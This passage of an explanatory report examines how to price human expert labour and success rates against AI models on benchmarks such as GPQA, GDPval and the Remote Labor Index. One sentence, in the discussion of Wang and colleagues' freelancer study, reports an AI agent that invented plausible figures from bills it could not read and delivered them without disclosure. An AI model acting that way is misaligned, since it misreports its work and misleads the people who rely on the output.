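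The baseliners had the opposite incentives, because they earned more by finishing quickly or giving up. Measured times may therefore be too short and some estimated times too long. When the contributor removed all the tasks with estimated times from the original data, the trend hardly changed, possibly because the models of the time almost never completed those tasks. The contributor warned that the result might not hold for later models.

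METR checked its time estimates for tasks that people later completed, and 80% were within a factor of four of the measured time. A task estimated at 16 hours could easily take 4 hours or 64. The check covers only tasks that at least one baseliner completed successfully, so the errors may be larger for tasks that nobody finished.

METR also identifies a bias that makes long tasks look too long. When estimates are this noisy, the tasks with the longest estimates are likely to include many overestimates. METR suggests that correcting for noise could lower the time horizons of the strongest models by about 30%, though it cannot rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. A 30% cut would roughly cancel the 28% to 47% increase from counting failed attempts, but the noise is too uncertain to rely on this. METR listed accounting for failed baselines among the changes it had not yet made.

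The shortage of long tasks became a practical problem as models improved. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the new suite as nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the number literally, partly because METR has often guessed the human times for long tasks. The interval treats those times as exact. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, accounting for uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by another 14%.

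Since May 2026, METR has warned on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page tracking the latest results, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR also says there that its task lengths probably overstate how long the work takes professionals who already know the project, as the comparison of contractors with maintainers suggests.

METR's latest update came out on 20 November 2026. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes an appendix on estimating difficulty and collecting baselines.

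Estimated task lengths can help rank tasks by difficulty, but they can't be used to calculate the cost of a successful human attempt because they don't include the success rate or the hours people spent on failed attempts.

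## Price the labour

The cost of an hour of expert work depends on who is paying and what the payment covers. Suppose a pharmacist who earns $60 an hour spends 10 minutes on a benchmark item and receives $10. If an agency adds 30% to the pharmacist's pay, the company that buys the answer pays $13. If a second pharmacist, billed at the same rate, spends 3 minutes checking the answer, the total is $16.90. A paper could report either $10 or $16.90 as the cost of a human answer.

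Someone choosing between an expert and an AI model needs the buyer's price. For a buyer, the cost of one attempt is

C = (paid hours × buyer's price per hour) + review and other costs of that attempt

Recruitment and other costs that do not recur with each attempt belong in a separate total.

### What a buyer pays for besides the answer

Labour costs include finding and testing experts before they answer any questions. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, staffed a benchmark of work by bankers, consultants, lawyers and doctors. Mercor interviewed candidates for 30 to 45 minutes and gave those who did well a paid test lasting one to two hours. It then checked in with the experts throughout the project and dropped those who underperformed. At $100 an hour, a two-hour test costs $200 per candidate.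 If half pass, the buyer spends $400 on tests for each expert it hires.

Experts also need time to understand the task. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts at METR's tasks and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Someone who answers many similar questions learns the format only once, so the average cost per answer falls.

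Reviewing work can be a large part of the cost of a small job. When Kwa and colleagues had people grade AI models' solutions to software issues, METR's maintainers averaged 3.5 minutes per solution and outside contractors averaged 8. Easier issues were quicker to grade, but a maintainer could fix some of them in only five minutes.

Idle time can raise the buyer's price or lower the worker's earnings. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists waiting for work and unpaid training among the reasons US data workers struggle to make ends meet. Suppose a job pays $90 an hour, but the worker spends one hour in five waiting. If the waiting is unpaid, the worker averages $72 an hour, including the waiting, and the buyer still pays $90 per hour of work. If the worker is an employee paid for waiting, each hour of work costs the employer $112.50.

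Erol and colleagues leave such overheads out of their main results for both models and people. They explain that their formula can include them by adding each item's quantity times its unit price to C. A comparison that adds review to the human's cost should also add it to the model's.

### Where the *Cost-of-Pass* prices come from

*Cost-of-Pass* calculates its prices by multiplying an hourly rate by a time per question, using the top of the range where the sources gave one. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with Indian pay rates. The final row comes from a separate test on Tau-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks for airlines and shops.

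| Benchmark | Hourly rate and its source | Time per item and its source | US price | Indian price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | $45–$100, test-preparation tutors | 12 minutes, contest rules | $20 | $4.55 |
| MATH-500 | $35–$60, mathematics tutors | 12 minutes, AIME's contest rules | $12 | $2.73 |
| GSM8K | $33–$55, mathematics tutors in New Jersey | 3.7 minutes, online workers in another study | $3.50 | $0.56 |
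| GPQA Diamond | $100, pay of GPQA's experts | 35 minutes, skilled non-experts | $58 | $29.17 |
| BBQ | $15, pay of BBQ's online workers | 24 seconds, BBQ's online workers | $0.10 | $0.034 |
| Two-digit addition | $10–$20, freelance data entry | 2–3 seconds, targets for schoolchildren | $0.02 | $0.0021 |
| Tau-bench | $20.59, US customer service wages | 6 minutes, average length of a customer service call | $2.06 | not estimated |

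For AIME and MATH-500, Erol and colleagues set pay at the rate tutors charge for teaching. They also apply AIME's 12 minutes per problem to MATH-500, although its problems range from fairly routine to as hard as AIME's.

The GSM8K time of 3.7 minutes per problem comes from a study in which online workers solved an average of 4.07 problems in 15 minutes. If the 4.07 includes only correct answers, the 3.7 minutes already include time spent on wrong ones, and dividing by the success rate would count that time twice.

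BBQ is the only row in which the pay and the time clearly come from the same workers. For two-digit addition, the time is a target for young children doing basic sums, usually with single digits. An adult who needed 10 seconds for a two-digit sum would cost about 5.6 cents at $20 an hour, nearly three times the published price.

The Tau-bench time is an average over all kinds of customer service calls, so it may not suit the benchmark's tasks. Call centres usually count unresolved calls in this average, so it is a reasonable starting point for estimating the cost of an attempt. Calculating the cost per solved problem also requires the share of calls that succeed.

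The table also mixes workers' pay with buyers' prices. Tutoring rates are what customers pay, and may include a website's commission. The GPQA and BBQ figures are what workers received, and the customer service wage excludes the employer's costs for benefits, supervision and equipment. The Tau-bench figure therefore probably understates the cost of human labour to a company deciding whether to automate its call centre.

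### Correct GPQA's time and accuracy together

The published GPQA price combines the experts' pay and the label creators' assumed accuracy with the 35 minutes that people from other fields spent on each question. A chemist should usually need less time for a chemistry question than a biologist who has to look up the basics. Rein's rough breakdown of GPQA's costs allows 15 minutes for an expert to validate another expert's question. At $100 an hour, an attempt costs $25. The validators matched the answer key 65% of the time, so a correct answer costs $25/0.65, or $38.46, if every question is equally hard. This is about a third less than the published price, even though it accounts for the experts' mistakes.

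| Time per attempt | Success rate | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 35 minutes | 100% | $58.33 |
| 35 minutes | 65% | $89.74 |
| 15 minutes | 100% | $25.00 |
| 15 minutes | 65% | $38.46 |

The published price of $58.33 is based on too much time and too high an accuracy, and the two errors partly cancel out. Correcting only the accuracy gives $89.74, which is further from the fully corrected price of $38.46 than the published price is. If experts always answer half the questions correctly and get the other half right 30% of the time, the 15-minute price rises to $54.17, still slightly below the published price.

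The 15-minute figure is approximate. The same breakdown allows 20 minutes for each non-expert validation, but Rein reports that non-experts spent over 35. If the experts also took 1.75 times as long as the breakdown suggests, an attempt would take about 26 minutes and a correct answer would cost $67.31. At 65% accuracy, the published price is correct only if experts need about 23 minutes per question. The validators also spent some of their time commenting on the questions rather than answering them.

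The MATH-500 price may contain similar errors. The six university students who tried MATH had three minutes per problem and averaged 72%. At $60 an hour, the top tutoring rate, each attempt would cost $3 and each correct answer at least $4.17, compared with the published $12. The students were not professional tutors, and they might have scored higher with 12 minutes per problem.

Time and accuracy also affect each other, because someone with longer to work can catch more mistakes. If researchers combine a short time from one study with a high score from another, they may therefore describe a performance that nobody has achieved. To calculate the labour cost of a correct answer, they need to measure time and accuracy in the same attempts.

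### What changes at Indian wages

When Erol and colleagues switched from American to Indian pay rates, the cost of a human answer fell by half on GPQA, by about 77% on AIME and MATH-500, and by about 90% on two-digit addition. A GPQA answer costs about three times as much as an AIME answer at American rates, and more than six times as much at Indian rates.

Some of this difference may come from the sources Erol and colleagues used. The Indian rate for GPQA, about $40 to $50 an hour, comes from Upwork, a freelance marketplace where researchers in India compete for clients worldwide. The rates for AIME, MATH-500 and GSM8K come from listings for tutors in India, whose customers are probably mostly local.

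The slight shift towards lightweight models at Indian rates occurs because a model's failures cost less when experts are paid less. On AIME, choosing the lightweight Llama-3.3-70B over o1 adds $7.82 per problem at American rates, but only $1.14 at Indian rates.

On the easiest tasks, whether a person or a particular model is cheaper can also depend on the worker's country. An attempt at a BBQ question costs about 4 cents with o1, 10 cents with an American worker and 3.4 cents with an Indian worker. On two-digit addition, o1 costs about the same as an American worker and nine times as much as an Indian one. Other models are cheaper than the Indian worker on both tasks, so this matters only to someone who has to use o1.

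The estimate assumes that experts in India work as quickly and accurately as the American experts in the original calculation. They may well, but the study did not test either group. The lower rate is also useful only to a buyer who can hire in India, so a hospital that needs a locally licensed pharmacist cannot use it.

### One more answer or a whole benchmark

Producing GPQA cost about $120,000, not counting Rein's own salary. In Rein's breakdown, an expert spends 30 minutes writing a question, two experts spend 15 minutes each checking it, and three skilled non-experts spend 20 minutes each trying to answer it. That is two hours of paid work, or about $200 per question at $100 an hour. Half of the money goes to the non-experts, whose attempts show whether people outside the field can find the answer online.

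At $200 per question, $120,000 would pay for about 600 questions. The Diamond subset contains 198, so the project cost about $606 per Diamond question. The cost of a GPQA question could therefore be given as $25 for one expert's attempt, $200 for producing a question, or $606 for producing one that survived the selection for Diamond. Only the $25 is comparable with a model's cost per answer, after an adjustment for the expert's mistakes.

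Professional tasks can cost much more to produce. Mercor says it spent more than $500,000 on the 200 tasks in the first version of its benchmark, or over $2,500 per task. Bencheck and colleagues estimate that a professional would need an average of 2.7 hours per task in the expanded version, ranging from half an hour to 20 hours. At $100 an hour, an average attempt would cost $270, roughly a ninth of the first version's production cost per task.

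Measuring people on an existing benchmark also has set-up costs. Suppose a researcher wants ten chemists to answer 20 questions each, at 15 minutes per question, and only half of the candidates pass the screening. Everyone involved costs $100 an hour.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 20 candidates, 30 minutes of staff time each | $1,000 |
| Paid screening tests | 20 candidates, 90 minutes each | $3,000 |
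| Instructions | 10 chemists, 30 minutes each | $500 |
| Answers | 200 answers, 15 minutes each | $5,000 |
| Review | 200 answers, 5 minutes each | $1,667 |
| Total | | $11,167 |

The average cost is $55.83 per answer, but one more answer from a chemist already in the study costs $33.33, which covers 15 minutes of work and 5 minutes of review. If each chemist answered 40 questions instead of 20, the average would fall to $44.58. At 65% accuracy, the original study would cost about $86 per correct answer.

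A researcher applying for funding needs the $11,167 total. A laboratory that already employs chemists and is deciding whether to send them the next question should use the $33.33 figure. A buyer who needs only one answer has to pay for the whole search for an expert, which can cost far more than the expert's time.

### What specialists charge in 2026

A rate based on a salary can differ greatly from what a study pays, even for the same kind of work. Kwa and colleagues price human labour at $143.61 an hour, the average salary of a mid-level Google engineer divided by 2,000 hours. At that rate, more than 80% of the AI agents' successful attempts cost less than a tenth of what a person would have.

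METR's own baseliners seem to have cost much less, roughly $59 an hour. That figure divides the more than $150,000 METR spent on baselining by the study's 2,529 hours of attempts, though the two totals may not cover the same work. An AI attempt that costs 10% as much as the Google engineer's time costs 24% as much as the time of someone paid $59 an hour. The agent is still much cheaper, but by a factor of about four instead of ten. This comparison also leaves out the cost of failed attempts by people and agents.

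Job advertisements suggest that $100 an hour is still a reasonable rate for scientists. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which collects rates from the job boards of companies that hire people to train and test AI, gives a median of $90 an hour for mathematics and science jobs open to US residents on 4 December 2026. *Geophysics Expert*, a Mercor listing on AITraining.jobs from the same month, offers $80 to $90 an hour to design and review benchmarks on mineral exploration.

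Some specialists can ask for much more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in October that recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. At $170 an hour, a 15-minute attempt at a physics question costs $42.50, and a correct answer costs at least $65.38 if the physicist succeeds 65% of the time.

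These are advertised rates for helping to train AI systems, so they are only a rough guide to what experts would accept for taking a test. Higher pay also may not attract the best experts. Rein found that people with the deepest expertise mostly have good jobs already and aren't looking for extra income, so GPQA had to appeal to their interest in the work.

Rates for similar work also vary widely between companies. Among law, medicine and finance jobs open to US residents, AITraining.jobs found a median of $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners, a 12.5-fold gap. Some of that gap probably reflects different jobs within a broad category. Including jobs in every country increases the widest gap to 25-fold, partly because the companies hire in different places.

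In mathematics and science, median hourly rates for US residents include $114 at AfterQuery and $37 at Invisible. At 15 minutes per attempt and 65% accuracy, a correct answer would cost about $44 at the higher rate and $14 at the lower one. But the lower rate may attract people who are slower or less accurate, which could cancel out the saving.

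## What studies that recorded human performance and cost have found

Few studies record both how often people succeeded and what the same people cost. METR, for example, counted its baseliners' failures and hours but has given only a rough total for its spending. Other studies have better cost data, but several leave out the people who failed.

### Diagnoses priced by the tests that doctors ordered

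*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested doctors on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each doctor started with a summary of two or three sentences, then asked questions and ordered tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model had the full case file and released only what the doctor asked for. If a doctor ordered a test that the published case did not mention, the model made up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would have hinted that the doctor was on the wrong track.

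The 21 doctors practised in the US or UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They gave 764 diagnoses on 56 cases, and 19.9% were correct. The best doctor got 41% right. A second language model graded each diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. A diagnosis counted as correct if it scored at least 4, meaning that the patient's care would stay largely the same. Microsoft's physicians graded 56 of the doctors' diagnoses as a check and mostly agreed with the model (Cohen's kappa 0.87).

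The average case cost $2,963, which covers investigating the patient's illness but does not measure the cost of the doctor's labour. Nori and colleagues charged a flat $300 for each visit and took test prices from a US health system's 2023 list. An AI system that asked the same questions and ordered the same tests would incur the same cost.

The doctors spent 11.8 minutes per case. At an assumed $150 an hour, that is $29.50 of labour, about 1% of the $2,963 bill. They diagnosed 19.9% of cases correctly, so a correct diagnosis costs at least $148 in labour. For a patient who sees several doctors in turn, the total bill per correct diagnosis would be less than $14,889 ($2,963 divided by 19.9%), because the second doctor would normally have the first doctor's test results.

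OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly with a simple prompt, and the tests and visits it ordered cost $7,850 per case. Microsoft's own system, in which o3 plays a panel of five doctors, reached 79.9% at $2,396 per case. These scores cover all 304 cases in the benchmark, while the doctors saw only the 56 most recent. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56, so the difference in cases doesn't explain their lead over the doctors.

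The doctors' working conditions might explain some of it. They could not use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. In a real clinic, they could look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and give two reasons for the ban. The cases are online, so a search might have turned up the answer, and some search engines show AI-written summaries, so the study would partly have tested AI.

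Both are good reasons to keep doctors off the open internet, but offline reference works would have avoided the same problems. Nori and colleagues also asked the doctors to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged quick answers. The 19.9% is best understood as the success rate of generalists working alone and from memory on cases that a journal chose for their difficulty and teaching value. Nori and colleagues say it is unrealistic to expect one doctor to master all these cases, and ask whether AI should be compared with a single doctor or a whole hospital team.

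### Success and pay for the same workers

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded the performance and cost of freelancers on 16 computer-based tasks, such as matching invoices, analysing stock data and designing a company's web page. They hired three people from Upwork for each task, choosing people with relevant education and current experience and screening their portfolios and client ratings. A tool recorded every key press and mouse click. Four AI agents did the same tasks.

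The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task and scored 84.6%. They did best on writing (94.4%) and worst on administrative and computation tasks (71.5%), such as copying figures from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet. One worker tried to extract the figures with a program, got poor results and abandoned the task.

Dividing $24.79 by 84.6% gives $29.30 per success, but this may not be the cost of a completed task, because programs check several steps of each task and workers can earn partial credit. The average could be 84.6% because about 85% of the workers did everything right and the others did nothing right, or because every worker missed something. In the second case, nobody completed a task and the cost per completed task is infinite. Calculating that cost requires the share of attempts that passed every check.

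OpenHands, an open-source agent, cost $0.94 per task with one model and $2.39 with another. Wang and colleagues report this as a saving of 90.4% to 96.2%, but that compares the cost per attempt, and the agent scored only 34.5% and 50.3%. Dividing the costs by the scores gives a saving of about 84% to 91%. Neither range includes the cost of checking the work. One agent that could not read a set of bills made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning it.

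The human figures also reflect some use of AI, because the freelancers could use any tools they liked, and about a quarter of their workflows involved it. People who used AI for individual steps were 24.3% faster than those who worked without it. Those who relied on it for whole tasks were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and correct its output. The $24.79 is therefore what a freelancer charges when AI tools are available, which is useful to a buyer but doesn't measure what people can do without AI.

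*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) directly reports the cost of correct answers for a much smaller task, deciding whether "they" is singular or plural in a text. Online crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 answers and $59.82 per 100 correct answers, which implies 68.5% accuracy. Local students were 80.8% accurate but cost $68.75 per 100 answers, or about $85 per 100 correct answers.

By this measure the crowdworkers are cheaper, but a buyer without an answer key also gets the mistakes, about 31 in the crowdworkers' batch and 19 in the students'. The buyer could hire three crowdworkers per item and take a majority vote. This would raise the price to $122.94 per 100 items. It would also raise accuracy to about 76%, if there are only two possible answers, every item is equally hard and the workers' mistakes are independent. The students would still be more accurate, for little more than half the price.

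Cost per correct answer can be lower for someone who guesses than for someone who tries. A person who tossed a coin for each item and charged $20 per 100 answers would get about half of them right, so 100 correct answers would cost $40, less than for either group. Studies that report this cost should therefore also report accuracy.

### Prices for work that somebody accepted

Freelance platforms are a good source of real prices, but a project usually enters a benchmark only after somebody has finished it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects, including product animations, floor plans and browser games. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, who sold the researchers samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The freelancers also reported how long each project had taken and what they had earned, or estimated a fair price for redoing it.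 The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60; the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

Mazeika and colleagues kept a project only if the human work was good enough for a reasonable client to accept. This makes the human success rate 100% by definition, as it is for the person whose answers become the labels in an exam-style benchmark. The freelancers also chose which samples to offer, and few people would offer a project that had gone badly. If three freelancers gave up on a job before a fourth finished it, the benchmark would include only the fourth person's price and hours.

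Suppose clients commission 100 projects at $632.60 each, accept 85, and lose a deposit of half the price on each of the other 15. They would spend about $688 per accepted project, $56 more than the benchmark would record. The true share of failed projects could be higher or lower than 15%, but it can't be calculated from a collection that includes only successful ones.

The same assumption affects the benchmark's measure of how much money AI saves, which Mazeika and colleagues call autoflation:

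autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest successful option for each project / total cost using freelancers)

As with the frontier cost-of-pass, the AI's cost counts as infinite if its work is unacceptable, and the project goes to a freelancer who is assumed never to fail. The percentage would change if freelancers failed more often on some kinds of projects than on others.

SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark, also uses freelance prices. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) reports that it has over 1,400 software tasks from Upwork with total payouts of $1 million, or roughly $700 per task. *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of longer professional tasks, notes that SWE-Lancer values each task at the amount actually paid. A real payout is better evidence of price than a wage table because a client agreed to pay it. But a payout for finished work doesn't show how many people tried the task first,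 or what their failed attempts cost them or the client.

*Can AI Freelancers Compete?* has a set of over 1,100 programming tasks with estimated prices. The average price is about $306, which would make the whole set worth about $340,000. The paper puts the total at roughly $1.6 million, so at least one of these figures appears to be wrong.

### The cost of checking and redoing AI work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed estimate of what checking costs. It presents an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and sales. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied the finished work. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the human work with AI work without being told which was which. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, equalled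 or beat the human work 47.6% of the time.

Graders who judged the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Picking winners at random would have produced 50% agreement. Many individual verdicts would probably have changed with a different grader, although averaging over hundreds of comparisons makes the overall score more stable.

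GDPval doesn't measure how often professionals succeed at its tasks. It uses a professional's work as the standard for the AI, and doesn't compare that work with a second professional's attempt at the same task. An equally good second professional would lose about half of such comparisons, even if all their work was usable.

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated labour costs by multiplying the professionals' self-reported hours, which other experts had reviewed, by the median US wage for each occupation. The averages were 404 minutes and $361 per task. They note that professionals this experienced probably cost more than the median wage.

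GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and cost less than a dollar, but a professional still has to check its draft. Patwardhan and colleagues used the graders' average time of 109 minutes, worth $86, as the cost of a check. They assumed that the professional would redo the whole task whenever the draft was not better than the human work, which was 61% of the time. The expected time is then

4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) = 360 minutes

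This makes the professional 1.12 times as fast as they would be working alone. The table shows how many times cheaper each model is before and after these costs. A figure below 1 means trying the model costs more than doing the task by hand.

| Model | Drafts better than the human work | Times cheaper, draft alone | Times cheaper, with checking and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 |
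| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 |

With GPT-5's speed and these review times, asking for one draft saves time only if more than 28% of drafts are good enough (113.5 minutes divided by 404). The professional could instead keep asking for new drafts until one is good enough, which raises the speed-up to 1.39. That figure is probably too high, because the calculation divides by an average success rate even though some tasks are harder for GPT-5 than others.

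*Counting the Bandages* (2026) points out that the modest speed-up of 1.12 assumes a rejected draft has to be redone from scratch. If rejected drafts took no time to fix, the speed-up would be 3.56, so the data are consistent with anything from 1.12 to 3.56.

Another GDPval result helps narrow this range. Patwardhan and colleagues asked new graders to rate GPT-5 drafts that had lost to the human work. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the others were "acceptable but subpar" or better than the human work. If professionals redid only the bad and catastrophic drafts, they would redo about 18% of all drafts (29% of the 61% that lost) and work about 2.2 times as fast as without AI.

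The 109 minutes may also be too long for an ordinary check. Graders compared at least two pieces of work and wrote detailed reasons for their choice, while a professional using AI needs to read only one draft. But *Counting the Bandages* notes that the cost model assumes the check catches every bad draft. The model also leaves out the damage from mistakes that get through. About 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts were rated catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

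This calculation assumes that nobody reviews the human work. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that supervisors commonly review such work and that it can be unsatisfactory. If every piece of human work needed the same 109-minute review, the speed-up from GPT-5 would rise from 1.12 to 1.20, even if all of it passed.

Checking the AI's work would also use up most of the saving on the Remote Labor Index. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, worth a total of $1,720. An attempt cost $2.34 on average across the agents, so running one agent on all 240 projects would cost about $560. Evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge whether a project was acceptable. At $22 an hour, the rate implied by the freelancers' average price and hours, checking each project once would cost another $1,000. The client would save about $160, and would lose money if two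 people checked each project, as they did in the study.

### How much the human times can vary

Estimates of human working time are uncertain enough to reverse some of these comparisons. GDPval's cost analysis uses an average of 404 minutes (6.7 hours) for the 220 tasks, but a summary table in the same paper gives an average of 9.49 hours and a median of 5 hours. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which uses the same tasks with added annotations from the company Snorkel AI, gives a median of 2.34 hours, less than half of GDPval's median.

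If the professionals needed only half of the 404 minutes and checking still took 109, using GPT-5 would slow them down, from 202 minutes to 237. *Joules-to-GDP* also introduces 83 new tasks with finished work by experts both with and without AI. These could allow a more direct comparison, but the paper describes the task times as estimates of expected effort.

*RealityBench* (2026), a benchmark on documenting physical work from images, estimated that one person's ratings of all 1,378 items would cost between $11 and $165. The human raters took 8 to 12 seconds per image while doing other things and did not know that anyone was timing them, so the estimate allows for faster work. The same job cost $16.36 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $30.05 with GPT-6 Astra, so a person could be cheaper than either model or several times as expensive. On judging whether the work was acceptable, the study could not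 distinguish the strongest models from a single rater.

*Buildrix* (2026), a benchmark of building engineering, reports a 100% success rate for engineers and 79% for AI agents. The engineers said they had spent 8 to 160 hours per task, while an agent's run took 9 minutes on average and cost $0.58. But the pilot had only eight tasks, with one engineer's score for each. Eight successes in eight attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. The study does not report the engineers' pay.

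In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), six people attempted each of 84 tasks in text-based computer programs and succeeded on 385 of 504 first attempts (76.4%). An AI agent succeeded on 209 of 252 (82.9%). The study measures effort by the amount of interaction, such as key presses, and uses the median for each task. This helps identify programs that are hard to use, but an employer would need the average working time and an hourly rate to calculate labour cost.

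Other benchmarks report costs only for the AI. For *EuroExec* (2026), experts wrote answers to 33 questions about executive decisions, and other experts graded them blind alongside the models' answers. The paper reports what the models' answers cost but not what the experts' answers cost. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated workplace, likewise plots success only against the agent's cost.

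### Which quantities each study measured

In the table, "failed attempts" means the study kept people's unsuccessful attempts in its results. "Assumed" means the study treated the human work as successful without testing whether it was.

| Study | Success | Failed attempts | Time | Pay | Checking cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nori and colleagues | Measured | Included | Measured | No; priced tests and visits | No |
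| Wang and colleagues | Measured, with partial credit | Included | Measured | Measured | No |
| *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* | Measured | Included | Rough range | Measured | No |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Assumed | No | Self-reported | Estimated from wages | Estimated, for AI work only |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Assumed | No | Self-reported | Self-reported | Time only, for AI work |
| SWE-Lancer | Assumed | No | No | Real payouts | No |
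| *RealityBench* | Measured | Included | Rough range | Estimated from wages | No |
| *Buildrix* | Measured on eight tasks | None occurred | Self-reported | No | No |
| *Beyond Task Completion* | Measured | Included | No; counted interaction | No | No |

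## Design a study that measures success and cost together

No study in the previous section recorded success, working time, pay and checking cost for the same people. Recording all four takes eight steps, and researchers have to finish the eighth before anyone makes a paid attempt.

| Step | What to choose | Sign of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the question | The kind of worker, the buyer and the tools | The conclusion is about "experts", but the study tested someone else |
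| 2. Draw the items | A random sample that keeps the hardest items | The sample has few or no items that models fail |
| 3. Choose the people | Qualified experts who did not write or review the items | Someone gives instant, perfect answers to items that take others half an hour |
| 4. Match the conditions | The AI's items, answer options, tools and scoring, with enough time to finish | Many attempts end exactly at the time limit |
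| 5. Set the pay | Hourly pay, with a small bonus for correct answers | Wrong answers arrive within a minute or two, or people drop hard items early |
| 6. Log the work | All working time, including failed attempts | The payroll shows more hours than the log |
| 7. Grade the answers | Graders who don't know whether a person or a model wrote the answer | Graders can guess the source |
| 8. Register the analysis | Outcomes, exclusions and sample size, all in advance | Exclusion rules first appear alongside the results |

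### The question decides whom to test

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) aims to compare AI with people in general, so it proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, needed specialists for its human baseline. They had at least two years of Python experience and either a PhD in a field such as molecular biology or equivalent industry experience. Both samples suit their studies' purposes, but only the specialists' results could help a laboratory budget for staff.

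A question about cost should specify the worker, the buyer and the tools. For example, what does a hospital pay for a correct dose calculation by a ward pharmacist who has the usual reference books but no AI? This wording determines whom to recruit, which hourly price to use and which tools to allow.

*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) advises against testing members of the research team, because they have their own ideas about how to do the task. A cost study should also exclude anyone who wrote, reviewed or corrected the items or tried them in a pilot. If the benchmark is public, other experts may have seen the items too, so researchers should ask participants after each one whether they recognised it.

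### Keep the hardest items

Cowley and colleagues also suggest screening out items that may be too difficult or frustrating, because people who lose interest give poor data. That is reasonable for their example, a test of how well people recognise new shapes, but it would bias a cost estimate. Suppose experts succeed 70% of the time on 90% of a benchmark's items and 20% of the time on the rest. At $58.33 per attempt, a correct answer costs $104.17 on average across the items. Dropping the hardest 10% raises the success rate only from 65% to 70%, but lowers the average cost by a fifth, to $83.33. Shorter sessions and a random mix of easy and hard items can keep people interested without removing any items.

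A purely random sample may contain too few of the items that matter most. If no model solves 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items, a sample of 100 will include about five of them. Researchers could instead draw 30 items at random from the 50 and 70 from the other 950, and weight each group's result by its share of the benchmark. If experts solve 40% of the first group and 70% of the second, their success rate on the whole benchmark is 68.5% (0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 70%). A simple average over the 100 sampled items would give 61%, because it gives the items no model solves six times their proper weight.

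Declerck and colleagues say the most glaring problem with SuperGLUE is that people answered only a small part of the test, while AI systems answered all of it. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, people answered 100 items, or 3% of the test. They scored 89.0%, and the best of five leading systems scored 92.4%. A random sample can be fair, but with only 100 items the human score has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, which is too wide to show that the system was better. Scoring the system on the same 100 items would have removed some of this uncertainty.

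### Give people and models the same task

Testing conditions can affect whether models or people appear more accurate. Kang and colleagues tested 20 models and a group of human participants on the same picture questions. Thirteen models beat people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, but only six beat people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. The researchers recommend using the second condition as the standard, giving models and people the same items, options and scoring, and letting people zoom in when the answer depends on a small detail.

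The answer format can also hide differences between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes two ways of scoring the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct option, but o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44% when they had to identify every correct option. Human virologists took the harder version. To show how useful a human score can be, Reed and colleagues add the virologists' result to a chart of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had taken the easier version. The caption discloses the mismatch, but a reader who looks only at the bars would overestimate the model's lead.

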